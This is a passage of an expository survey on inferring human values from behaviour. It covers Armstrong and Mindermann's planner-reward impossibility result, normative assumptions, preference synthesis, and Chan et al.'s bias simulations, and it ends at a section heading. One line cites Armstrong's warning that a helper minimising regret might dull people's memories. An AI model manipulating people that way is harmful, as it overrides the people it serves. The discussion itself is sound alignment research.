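A preference for simplicity also doesn't distinguish a person's wants from their opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with the policy π, then so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two pairs differ in complexity by at most a couple of minus signs. For example, someone who wants friends and is fairly good at making them is about as simple to describe as someone who wants to be alone and is bad at it in exactly the corresponding way.

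"About as simple" allows some difference in complexity. Observers who favour simplicity commonly halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. The same reviewer complained that the constants in the submitted version might be large and asked for upper limits on them. This complaint matters more for the longer constructions than for the minus signs, which take few bits in most languages.

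### Irrational planners with no regret

All four pairs in the table explain the same behaviour. Two of the degenerate pairs combine an irrational planner with zero regret, as in the earlier case of the coerced person whose forced behaviour happened to suit them. The rational planner also fits R_π, because doing what the person does always earns the maximum reward of 1.

| Planner | Reward function | Does the planner deviate? | Regret |
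|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Yes, it ignores all rewards | 0 |
| Greedy | R_π | Yes, it ignores later rewards | 0 |
| Negative of greedy | −R_π | Yes, it takes the lowest immediate reward | 1 in every situation with a choice |
| Rational | R_π | No | 0 |

(Armstrong and Mindermann give the regret in the third row as −1, but by their own definition regret is never negative.)

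The person with the indifferent planner has no regret because someone who wants nothing loses nothing by any choice. Anyone who measured irrationality by regret would therefore judge this person perfectly rational. The last row is equally a problem for an observer, because it means that behaviour doesn't reveal whether a person is irrational, let alone how.

### The part that remains a conjecture

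The results so far show that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the sensible pair, the one that fits human judgements about who is being rational. The sensible pair might still be the simplest of all by a small margin. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably more complex than the simplest pair, but their arguments for this are mostly qualitative.

A rule about complexity makes clear what they would have to show. Describing two objects takes about as many bits as describing one of them and then describing the other to someone who already has the first. A planner-reward pair determines the policy, so

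K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π),

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the pair when given the policy. For the degenerate pairs, this term is close to zero. The conjecture is that for the sensible pair it is large.

Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that human bias takes a great deal of information to describe. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. But the policy already contains much of this information, because it records what each person would pay in every situation. It doesn't record that paying more because of a social security number is an error, while paying more for better chocolate is not. The conjecture depends on whether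 a short rule could capture all such distinctions or a long list is needed.

The second, more direct argument starts from the fact that people who agree about what somebody does can still disagree about whether it was rational. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational in the Allais choices, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even the order of the questions in a survey can affect how people describe their own values. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging that may be missing from the person's own policy.

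This is good evidence that the last term isn't zero, but weaker evidence that it is large. Picking one of a thousand rival judgements takes only about ten bits, so the disagreements would have to cover a great many separate matters for the term to be large.

Finally, people have tried to explain rationality for thousands of years and have not found a simple procedure for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative rather than a proof.

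Critics reply that the sensible pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy. If a person has wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour may work by calculating exactly those two things. The last term would then be small, because the instructions "find the shortest program for this policy and read off its parts" would be nearly enough to recover the pair. Neither side has a proof, but defenders of the conjecture can answer that the brain may not divide neatly into those two parts, and that nobody has found a simple way to extract a person's biases from their policy.

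The critics add that the argument, if it worked, would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they could always replace these with an empty starting point and a single law that lists everything that happens. Yet most people trust simplicity to find the real laws. This degenerate physics would still predict every event correctly, which is often all anyone needs, whereas a helper needs the reward function itself to do better than the person does. However, physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they too need the right division between laws and conditions. The comparison makes the conjecture look less secure but doesn't refute it.

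The conjecture's status changed as the paper developed. The version Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to the conference relied on a formal assumption that information about bias stays complex even given the policy. The reviewer who had worried about the constants called this a strong assumption without a justification, but later found the authors' explanation convincing.

### Two claims about information

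Gorman and Armstrong rely on the earlier paper for a stronger statement. They write that it shows the pair (R, p) to have "strictly more information" than π, and express this as

H(R, p) > H(π).

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer is. If X can take several values x,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2.

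The inequality is nearly right, and deriving it takes two steps. An observer's uncertainty about the pair and the policy together is their uncertainty about the pair, plus whatever uncertainty about the policy remains once they know the pair. Nothing remains, because π = p(R). The joint uncertainty is also their uncertainty about the policy, plus whatever remains about the pair once they know the policy. Therefore

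H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π).

The last term is never negative, so H(R, p) is at least H(π). It is strictly greater only if the observer gives some probability to two different pairs that yield the same policy. (This assumes that the observer is considering a list of separate pairs and that the entropies are finite.)

Suppose an observer of the viewer considers four explanations equally likely. Three yield "watch": a rational planner with a tiredness cost of 1, a short-sighted planner with a cost of 5, and a minimising planner with a cost of 5. The fourth, a rational planner with a cost of 5, yields "bed". The entropy of the planner-cost pair is 2 bits. The policy is "watch" with probability 3/4, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. The difference, about 1.19 bits, is the observer's average remaining uncertainty after seeing what the viewer does. If the observer had considered only the two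 rational explanations, both entropies would be 1 bit and no uncertainty would remain. Gorman and Armstrong's strict inequality therefore holds for an observer who considers a wide range of planners, but not for every observer.

Entropy also can't settle the conjecture about complexity. It measures an observer's uncertainty across all the pairs they are considering, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single pair. An observer unsure which of the three degenerate pairs is correct would satisfy the strict inequality, even though each of those pairs is hardly more complex than the policy. Gorman and Armstrong also state that values and irrationalities together are strictly more complex than policy, and in 2022 they were still citing Armstrong and Mindermann's earlier paper for this. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured it for the sensible pair but did not prove it.

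Their other claim is that p and π together reveal R. In terms of entropy, this means H(R | p, π) = 0, which requires the planner to return a different policy for each reward function that the observer considers possible. The indifferent planner fails this requirement completely, and a much more ordinary planner also fails it.

Suppose an observer knows that the viewer is short-sighted. On a tired morning, every option might be worth 5 less to the viewer than after a good night's sleep, or every option might be worth 4 more. Adding the same amount to every option's immediate reward doesn't change which one a short-sighted planner picks, so the viewer watches in the evening and does the same things in the morning in both cases. Even with perfect knowledge of the planner and the policy, the observer couldn't tell whether the viewer hates being tired or enjoys it.

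Under this planner, the viewer's attitude to tired mornings can never affect action, so it is one of the preferences that Gorman and Armstrong set aside. Yet disliking tiredness is a normal preference, and it is the one this viewer most needs a helper to know about. The observer could offer the viewer a choice between feeling tired immediately and not feeling tired. But to learn about the mornings from the answer, the observer would have to assume that tiredness matters equally to the viewer now and in the morning, and nothing in the planner or the policy guarantees that.

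### Objections to the simplicity argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The complexities in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an extremely long program. They therefore consider only reasonable languages, in which the steps for building the degenerate pairs are short. The invented language fails this test because it would need a very long program to put a minus sign in front of each half of the sensible pair. A less extreme language could keep those steps short and still give the sensible pair the shortest program. The degenerate pairs would then be only slightly more complex, but the conjecture would be false. Whoever designed such a language would already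 have to know the sensible pair, so the language couldn't help an observer find it. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

**Running time.** Some short programs are very slow, and a brain has to act quickly. The greedy planner with R_π looks wasteful, because it checks every available action and has to work out what π would do each time. With ten actions, it runs π ten times. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider measures that add a penalty for time, such as

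Kt = length of p + length of R + log(running time),

and a harsher version that adds the running time itself. The indifferent planner escapes both penalties, since it runs π once and never looks at the reward. The greedy planner can escape them if it is allowed to read the program that calculates the reward. When it recognises a program of the form "1 for doing what π does", it skips the comparison and simply runs π. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and it shows again that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, not that the sensible pair is far from it.

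They also reject limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow others. For example, a planner could ignore rewards and follow π on weekdays, and be greedy for R_π at weekends. Changing which days each rule covers can split the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

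The computer scientist Rohin Shah noted in his introduction to a repost of Armstrong's essay that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method of favouring simple explanations. He still took the proof as a sign that other methods would fail.

**Obvious constraints.** A reader of the same essay argued that a few everyday observations would be enough. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he thought ruled out the theory that he wants to be stabbed and is bad at getting what he wants. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but replied that a vast number of others are simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would amount to specifying the right one by hand. The reader countered that each test removes whole classes of bad explanations at once. They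 didn't resolve how many tests an observer would need. Both accepted that the tests are extra assumptions about what people want, the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

**Explanatory power across tasks.** Shah also objected that a bias is a good explanation because it appears in many situations where people want different things, and complexity doesn't capture this. Short-sightedness, for example, can explain late nights, small pensions and missed dental appointments if we assume a simple want in each case. He proposed judging a planner by how simple a reward function it needs, on average, to explain behaviour in a task the observer hasn't seen.

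As a made-up example, suppose the sensible planner takes 1,000 bits to describe and the reward function for each task takes 50. For 20 tasks, the sensible explanation takes 1,000 + 20 × 50 = 2,000 bits. The greedy planner takes almost no bits to describe, but its reward function for each task has to contain all of the person's behaviour in that task, which could take 1,050 bits. If the observer describes each reward function separately, the total could reach 20 × 1,050 = 21,000 bits.

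The advantage disappears if the observer describes all the reward functions together. The greedy explanation can then store the 1,000 bits about the person's reasoning once, inside the rewards, and its total falls back to about 2,000 bits. Shah's test therefore depends on assuming that what a person wants in each task is simple on its own, which goes beyond a general preference for simplicity. This assumption about people is plausible, but it doesn't separate the sensible pair from its negative, because reversing the planner and all 20 reward functions adds very few bits to any of them. Shah expected this, and suggested breaking the tie by assuming that on simple tasks people are closer to rational than to the reverse. He also accepted that matters are less clear when an observer wants to explain someone's whole life at once, without a ready-made division into tasks.

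## Assumptions that could single out one planner

The impossibility results apply to people as much as to machines. A neighbour who sees the viewer's light on at midnight can observe only behaviour, yet will probably attribute the late night to short-sightedness, as will most other neighbours. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about each other that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

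A normative assumption favours one of two planner-reward pairs that yield the same policy, p(R) = p′(R′), which observation alone can never do. *Normative assumptions: regret* describes two equivalent ways to apply such an assumption. Suppose the viewer says in the morning, "I shouldn't have stayed up." A short-sighted planner could produce this remark, and so could a rational planner whose reward function includes a taste for complaining. If the two pairs were equally probable before the remark, they are equally probable after it. An observer who assumes that people usually mean such remarks can then multiply the odds of short-sightedness by, say, four, which makes it 80% probable. Or the observer can start with odds of four to one in favour of short-sightedness and make no correction after the remark. Both methods give the same result, but one may be much easier to compute.

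These assumptions are easy to overlook because nearly everybody makes them. People mostly agree about who is angry, and they mostly agree that drink impairs judgement. An observer without such assumptions could badly misjudge people. In the discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one participant imagines aliens who see people pass up chances of easy profit and conclude that people don't want to be rich. A human observer would say that people hadn't noticed the chances. Another participant suggests checking this by pointing out a chance and seeing whether the person takes it, but admits that it is hard to tell what somebody has noticed, since they may have seen the chance long ago and forgotten it.

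In *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, a 2018 post, Armstrong calls the problem of learning people's values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He hopes researchers can find out which assumptions people already use, instead of having to derive the right ones from first principles. Agreement between people is evidence that they share assumptions, but not that those assumptions are right.

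### Expressions of regret

Armstrong's first candidate assumption is that people's feelings and expressions of regret are accurate. Regret here means the ordinary feeling, not the shortfall in reward defined earlier.

In his example, somebody has an equal chance of receiving a sword or a phone, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Four numbers, any of which can be negative, describe this person's rewards:

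- α is the extra reward for getting the sword rather than the phone.
- β is the extra reward for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is a further reward for saying "happy" if the gift was the sword.
- δ is a further reward for saying "happy" if the gift was the phone.

The person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. Saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy" in the first case, and β + δ more in the second. Armstrong considers only two planners, the perfectly rational one and its negative, which always does the worst thing available. For the rational planner to produce these remarks, β + γ must be at least 0 and β + δ at most 0, so

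γ ≥ −β ≥ δ.

For the anti-rational planner, the signs reverse:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

Neither condition involves α. The person could not choose which gift arrived, and they may simply like or dislike making a particular remark, so their behaviour is not evidence of which gift they wanted. If we assume that their expression of regret is accurate, we can add the condition α ≥ 0, which excludes every reward function on which they would rather have had the phone.

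The anti-rational planner is still possible, for example with α = 1, β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = 1. This person wants the sword and also wants to lie about it, by grumbling at the sword and praising the phone, but fails to lie both times. An indifferent planner, which Armstrong leaves out of the example, would also remain possible. The assumption therefore gives the observer information about what the person wants but not about their planner.

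A reader objected that the inequalities don't follow from the behaviour, because the observer knows only that the two rewards for saying "happy" add up to at least 0 after the sword, and each reward is a coefficient multiplied by a reward term of unknown size. If the term multiplied by γ had a size of 2, for example, the condition would be β + 2γ ≥ 0. The values β = −1 and γ = 0.6 satisfy this, although γ is smaller than −β. Armstrong replied that he had meant every term to have a size of 1, with only the coefficients setting the weights. The inequalities do follow once that missing assumption is added.

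To tell the two planners apart, Armstrong lets the person act to raise or lower the chance of getting the sword. A person who says they are happy with the sword looks rational if they tried to get it and anti-rational if they tried to avoid it. They could still be rational about getting swords and anti-rational about remarks, but that planner takes longer to describe. If the person's efforts match their remarks in many such trials, an observer who prefers simple explanations can conclude that they are probably rational. Simplicity can help here because the assumption has fixed the sign of α; without that assumption, it couldn't separate a pair from its negative.

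The weakness is that people don't always express regret sincerely. Someone who thanks a beloved but formal relative for a phone may well have wanted the sword. An observer can add exceptions for politeness, embarrassment and so on, but each one adds complexity and reduces the advantage of simplicity. Another reader imagined a person who would regret any choice, so their regret carries no information. Armstrong also warns that an observer who relies on regret alone may end up merely minimising it, which a helper could do by dulling people's memories as well as by giving them what they want.

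He suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine. In a later post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), he considers training a machine on a database of statements that people have labelled as true or misleading, but notes that the labels are also human answers, which can be biased or dishonest.

### Willingness to give up a bias

In the discussion where he proposed judging planners by their explanatory power, Shah also said that he calls his biases biases because he would accept a well-designed change to himself that removed them. Most people would presumably give up anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on what they are willing to pay, but keep their love of chocolate. This test could rule out the explanation that the viewer's late nights are rational, because someone for whom watching has a total reward of 2 would turn down a treatment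 that sent them to bed.

But the person's planner also produces the decision to accept a treatment, so the test can miss a bias that affects decisions about one's own mind. The present-biased viewer, who sincerely promises an early night and then stays up, would accept the treatment the day before and refuse it on the evening itself, and somebody has to decide which answer counts. The self-defeating viewer poses a harder problem, because a planner that minimises total reward refuses any treatment that would raise it.

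Shah admitted that the word "well-designed" hides a lot of complexity. The treatment must remove the bias without changing what the person wants, so whoever designs it must already be able to tell the two apart. He thought the underlying requirement was that people's values are stable on reflection, meaning that a person should still say they would choose an action after hearing its consequences. He didn't consider this a good solution, because when people's words and behaviour conflict, the behaviour may be the better guide to their values.

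The test also separates wants from planning errors differently than the planner model does. Someone might gladly take a pill to stop longing for a former partner. The longing is still a want, and the person may plan very well in pursuing it, so it belongs in R rather than p. A test based on acceptance would instead class it with anchoring, as a planning error.

### What goes on inside

Remarks and choices about treatment are both part of a person's policy. How the person arrives at an action is a different kind of evidence, which the theorem about policies doesn't cover. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker.

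Alice has a full house, kings and tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards that her opponent Bob could be holding, only the two remaining tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing as if he had a very strong hand. Instead of folding, she calls, which means staying in and comparing hands. She may want money and expect to win it, or she may be attracted to Bob and expect to lose, hoping that letting him win will flatter him. In this hand, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

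Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call, but anyone reading them would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

Armstrong accepts in *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice* that Alice's friends could normally tell whether she loves Bob or money without opening her head. They could watch how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But he argues that this works only because we already assume a great deal about how people in love behave. An agent could love Bob and yet act, in every situation, exactly as a money-lover would, but we dismiss this possibility because such an agent doesn't seem human.

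Reading the program also requires an assumption, because the variable names may be misleading. Suppose somebody renames "chance of winning" in the first program to "chance of losing". The program runs as before and Alice still calls, but she now appears to want to lose and to judge her cards very badly. The symbol grounding problem, as philosophers call it, is the question of what internal symbols refer to. It is harder for a brain than for a program, because neurons don't have names.

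Armstrong proposes finding out what each internal variable tracks. If a signal in Alice's brain rises whenever her cards are strong compared with Bob's, it is probably an estimate of winning. An observer has to choose the signals carefully, because a contrived enough combination of them can match almost anything. A signal that tracks something badly is also hard to interpret. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Alice has a terrible model of how Bob connects words. She may be trying to understand him and failing, or she may be losing their game on purpose. Armstrong thinks an observer could favour the first reading if the faulty part belongs to something that is otherwise clearly a model of Bob. He adds that brain scans can to some extent show how a brain handles particular concepts, which might help connect its signals with their meanings.

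The method works only if the agent contains something to interpret, such as an estimate of how likely it is to win. The button-pressing agent described earlier contains nothing like that.

### People's stories about themselves

Anchoring is one of the biases people most readily agree on. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong asks why nobody defends it as a genuine preference for paying prices close to random numbers. He imagines three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, people in a quiet university room hear a high or low number and then offer correspondingly more or less for a product. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them instead, and Armstrong expects their offers to rise or fall again. In the third, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world.

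The behaviour is the same each time, but Armstrong would call it a bias in the first version, perfectly rational in the third and something in between in the second. He explains this by arguing that rationality is largely a theory of what doesn't matter. People accept the time of day as a reason to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, but they don't accept a random number as a reason to change a preference. Pride and reputation count as reasons because they feature in the stories people tell about themselves, which are mostly about a few rich emotions such as shame and joy. People dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks that they could lose without becoming a different person.

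A reader connected this with money pumps, which philosophers and economists often use to demonstrate irrationality. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and can end up with the original item and less money. But a person who enjoyed the swapping would be paying for entertainment. The reader wrote that calling the loss a mistake requires an account of the sort of things people care about, which behaviour alone doesn't provide.

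Stories can provide some of it, but Armstrong concedes that they are vague and inconsistent, and that people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently. The three versions are also a thought experiment, and the judgments about them are his own.

He later turned the idea into a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode, introduces the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which a machine does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions. Its central assumption is that preferences are located in people's mental models. When somebody thinks "I wish I were rich rather than poor", they compare two imagined situations that differ in one respect and mark one as better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. A machine would collect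 partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, chosen so as not to push the person towards an answer. It would extend them to unfamiliar situations, give each a weight according to its strength, and add them up:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + …

Each U is an extended preference, each w is its weight, and the total serves as the person's reward function. Any action of the person's that fails to maximise the total counts as an error of the planner.

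Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, change the weights of other preferences. Suppose someone gives visiting a sister abroad a weight of 3 and avoiding the flight a weight of 4, so the total favours staying at home by 1. They also wish they weren't afraid of flying. If that wish halves the weight of avoiding the flight to 2, the total favours the visit by 1, and staying at home becomes a mistake. If the wish cuts the weight by only a fifth, to 3.2, staying at home is still what the person wants. Armstrong accepts that his method leaves many choices of this kind open and hopes that most of them won't matter much, but in this example the size of the cut determines whether staying at home is irrational.

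The agenda deals better with false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the machine records the wish for happiness and respect, and would steer them elsewhere if they were wrong about the relationship. It wouldn't correct selfishness or bigotry, since its purpose is to represent the person's own values. People also often reject any account of their "true" preferences because someone else produced it, and the agenda has no settled way to handle this.

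One reader doubted that existing techniques could extend partial preferences as the agenda requires. He valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, and put the chance that his approach would lead to safe AI at 10% or more. In a follow-up, *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and came to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them.

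### Why more data doesn't replace a model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argues that gathering more data can't replace normative assumptions. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible series of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks that even this problem is far from solved.

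To do better than a person, a machine needs a model of the person's mistakes to identify which behaviour to discard. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also predicts their mistakes, and a machine that follows it can only imitate that person. Accuracy can't determine which model of mistakes to choose either, because two models can make the same predictions but classify different behaviour as mistaken. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

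He doubts that describing human imperfection would be any easier than completely describing human behaviour. Asking what the brain is built to maximise doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. Progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks scientists are more likely to find the question ill-defined.

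Christiano's argument isn't a proof, and he grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational. He expects these models to fail for designing a city or running a company. Where researchers already know the reward, they can learn a person's errors by comparing the person's behaviour with it, but then they have to assume that the same errors occur elsewhere. A reader of Christiano's post proposed that when a person's preference is unclear, a machine should protect their ability to decide for themselves, even if that means satisfying their other preferences less well. The machine could then act without inferring the unclear preference, but the proposal relies on a judgement that being able to decide is worth that sacrifice.

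Another option is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the assumed model better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study programs that learn a reward function from people's judgements of which behaviour is better. Every such program uses a model of how people form those judgements, and a poor model can lead to a poor approximation of what they want. They ran studies with people to test whether stated preferences could be brought closer to the model. This approach suits settings where the researcher asks the questions, but it can't identify the planner behind past behaviour. A person who learns to answer as the model predicts may also be reporting their wants more faithfully, or may just have learned the model.

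### Discovering values or defining them

If observation can't confirm a normative assumption, it is unclear what would make one correct. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong answers that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function. In his view, we can judge an assumption about regret only by whether we find it a good definition, because there is no independent true reward function for it to approximate. One reader replied that Armstrong was assuming there are no moral facts to discover, and that someone who believes in such facts could accept the rest of the post.

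The disagreement sharpened in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, where Armstrong argued that human values "don't exist in the world" for anyone to learn, whereas people's models of each other's values do. A critic answered that these models can be wrong. I may think that you want X but, with more information and time to reflect, conclude that you want Y. A machine that copied my present opinion would serve X. Armstrong asked what it could mean for the other person to "actually" want Y. The critic had only a rough definition, the conclusion one would reach after long reflection, but rejected any machine that treated present opinion as final.

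The critic has a strong point, because people do misjudge each other. If everyone in a village believed that a girl who wanted to study was confused about what she wanted, a definition based on their shared judgements would make them right. Armstrong can reply that her own preferences and meta-preferences should decide, and his agenda gives them that role. But trusting her over the village is another normative assumption, and many people would call it correct rather than just convenient.

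The critic also argued that extracting people's shared assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, since behaviour doesn't determine either. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but thought that both could be done by looking inside the brain. The critic replied that looking inside requires assumptions of its own. For example, when I imagine what you want, my brain contains a small model of you, including your likes and dislikes, and an observer has to know that these aren't mine. Armstrong conceded that he might have been glib about what neuroscience could do. The critic expected most neuroscientists to say that the task would still be impossible in ten years, but considered this the most promising approach to learning values at the time.

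Both still treated preferences as what had to be found or defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment work should stop treating preferences as basic, whether in describing what people are like, learning about them or deciding what is good for them. If preferences come from something deeper, such as a person's reasons or ideals, then a reward function is at best a summary of that source, and two different summaries might serve equally well.

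## What happens when the assumed planner is wrong

An observer who infers what a person wants from their behaviour has to assume some planner, and nobody can write one that matches a real person exactly, so it matters in practice how much harm a slightly wrong planner does. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and proofs. In a typical simulation, researchers write a reward function and a biased planner, use them to generate behaviour, and give that behaviour to an inference program that assumes a different planner. They then compare the inferred reward function with the one they wrote.

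Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested eight biases in this way. They call a planner irrational if it has positive regret for at least one candidate reward function, meaning that it returns a policy with a lower expected value than the best one.

Chan and colleagues' definition agrees with Gorman and Armstrong's if every possible reward function is a candidate. With a shorter list, it can miss a deviation. For example, the indifferent planner matched the rational one on two of the late-night viewer's three reward functions, so Chan and colleagues would count it as rational if those two were the only candidates. Their definition also settles some questions that Gorman and Armstrong leave open, because its rational planner knows the real probabilities of events and maximises expected reward.

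### Altering the Bellman equation term by term

Chan and colleagues create their biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation. Write V(s) for the total reward that a person can expect from situation s onwards if they act as well as possible. Then

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. P is the probability that the action leads to s′, so the sum is an average over the situations the person might end up in, and "max" picks the action with the highest average. Since V appears on both sides, the planner starts with a guess, such as 0 everywhere, and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

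Watching is worth 3 − 5γ to the late-night viewer, so lowering γ affects the evening's choice in the same way as lowering β in the earlier model of present bias.

| Part changed | Bias | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Random error | An average that gives better actions more weight, followed by a Boltzmann-rational choice |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Each probability raised to the power n, then rescaled so that they add up to 1 |
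| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Each probability multiplied by exp(ω[r + γV]), then rescaled |
| Reward | Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale | log(1 + r) for a gain and −c log(1 − r) for a loss |
| Sum | Caring only about the most intense moment | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | A smaller γ |
| Discounting | Short planning horizon | Only h rounds of the calculation |
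| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) |

Every bias has a number that controls its strength. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time. Someone with an illusion of control of n = 2 behaves as if it succeeded 94% of the time. With n = 0.1, they behave as if it succeeded only 53% of the time, so a small n produces the opposite of an illusion of control. An optimist with ω = 3.16 who faces two equally likely outcomes, worth 1 and 0, acts as if the better one were 96% likely.

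### When a bias makes wants easier to infer

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random worlds, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Every action could lead to either of two situations. Three of the situations gave a reward when a simulated person left them, and each of those rewards could take four values, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw the person take 3, 15 or 30 steps, then updated the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule.

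Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is −log q if the observer finally assigns probability q to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. An observer who ignored the behaviour and considered all 64 candidate reward functions equally likely would score log 64, or about 4.16.

When the observer knew the person's bias exactly, seven of the eight biases, all except the one that alters the reward, led to better inferences than rational behaviour did for at least one strength of the bias. Chan and colleagues had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. With 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 led to the best inferences, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and random error with λ = 10. However, they chose the best strength for each bias before running this comparison, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse,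 so the result doesn't show that human biases usually help an observer.

This is because rational people with different wants often do the same thing. In another simulation, a person crosses a frozen lake that has a hole and two rewards, one worth 4. A rational person detours round the hole towards the reward worth 4, whether the other is worth 1 or 0. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the other reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An observer who knows that this person plans only five steps ahead can therefore tell whether the other reward is worth 1 or 0 to them.

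Mutual information measures how much a policy reveals about a reward function:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π).

Mutual information is the drop in the observer's uncertainty about the reward function once they know the policy. In one of their proofs, Chan and colleagues consider a choice between an option with some positive value and an option worth nothing. Suppose the positive value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always takes that option, so the observer can't learn its value from their behaviour, and the mutual information is 0. A Boltzmann-rational person with λ = 1 takes it about 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on the value. An observer who watches for long enough can identify the value from the frequency, so the mutual information is log 3, the maximum. This advantage depends on knowing λ, since doubling λ changes behaviour in the same way as doubling the value.

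Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. The driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars in it and to keep up speed, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver gives to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight, so the observer, who knew the planning horizon, gained only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39 (log 4). Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but if they cared enough they went off the road to overtake the car in front. The observer gained 0.70 nats from the three-step drivers and 0.56 from the five-step drivers, about what one learns by splitting four equally likely weights into two and two, or into one and three.

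A second inference method, more practical for large problems, gave a similar result. The similarity between the inferred and true weights, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.999 for a horizon of three steps and 0.350 for seven. But Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true weights, which an observer of a real driver would not know.

### When the observer mistakes a bias for noise

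Observers seldom know a person's bias, and many assume Boltzmann rationality by default. When Chan and colleagues had their observer assume this about biased people, its inferences became much worse, in some cases worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

Evidence can do this kind of harm by making the observer confident in the wrong answer. Ten late nights in a row are too many to be random errors, so an observer who allows only for noise will conclude that the late-night viewer is better off watching. If an observer of the random worlds lowers the probability of the true reward function from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.91.

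In the frozen lake example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because the larger one is beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality thinks the person considered both rewards, and infers that the distant one can't be much larger.

An observer doesn't need a perfect model to avoid most of this harm. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength made much better inferences than one who assumed noise. An observer who attributed a short planning horizon to a low discount factor, or the reverse, also did better than one who assumed noise. But the observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

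### Learning the planner from data

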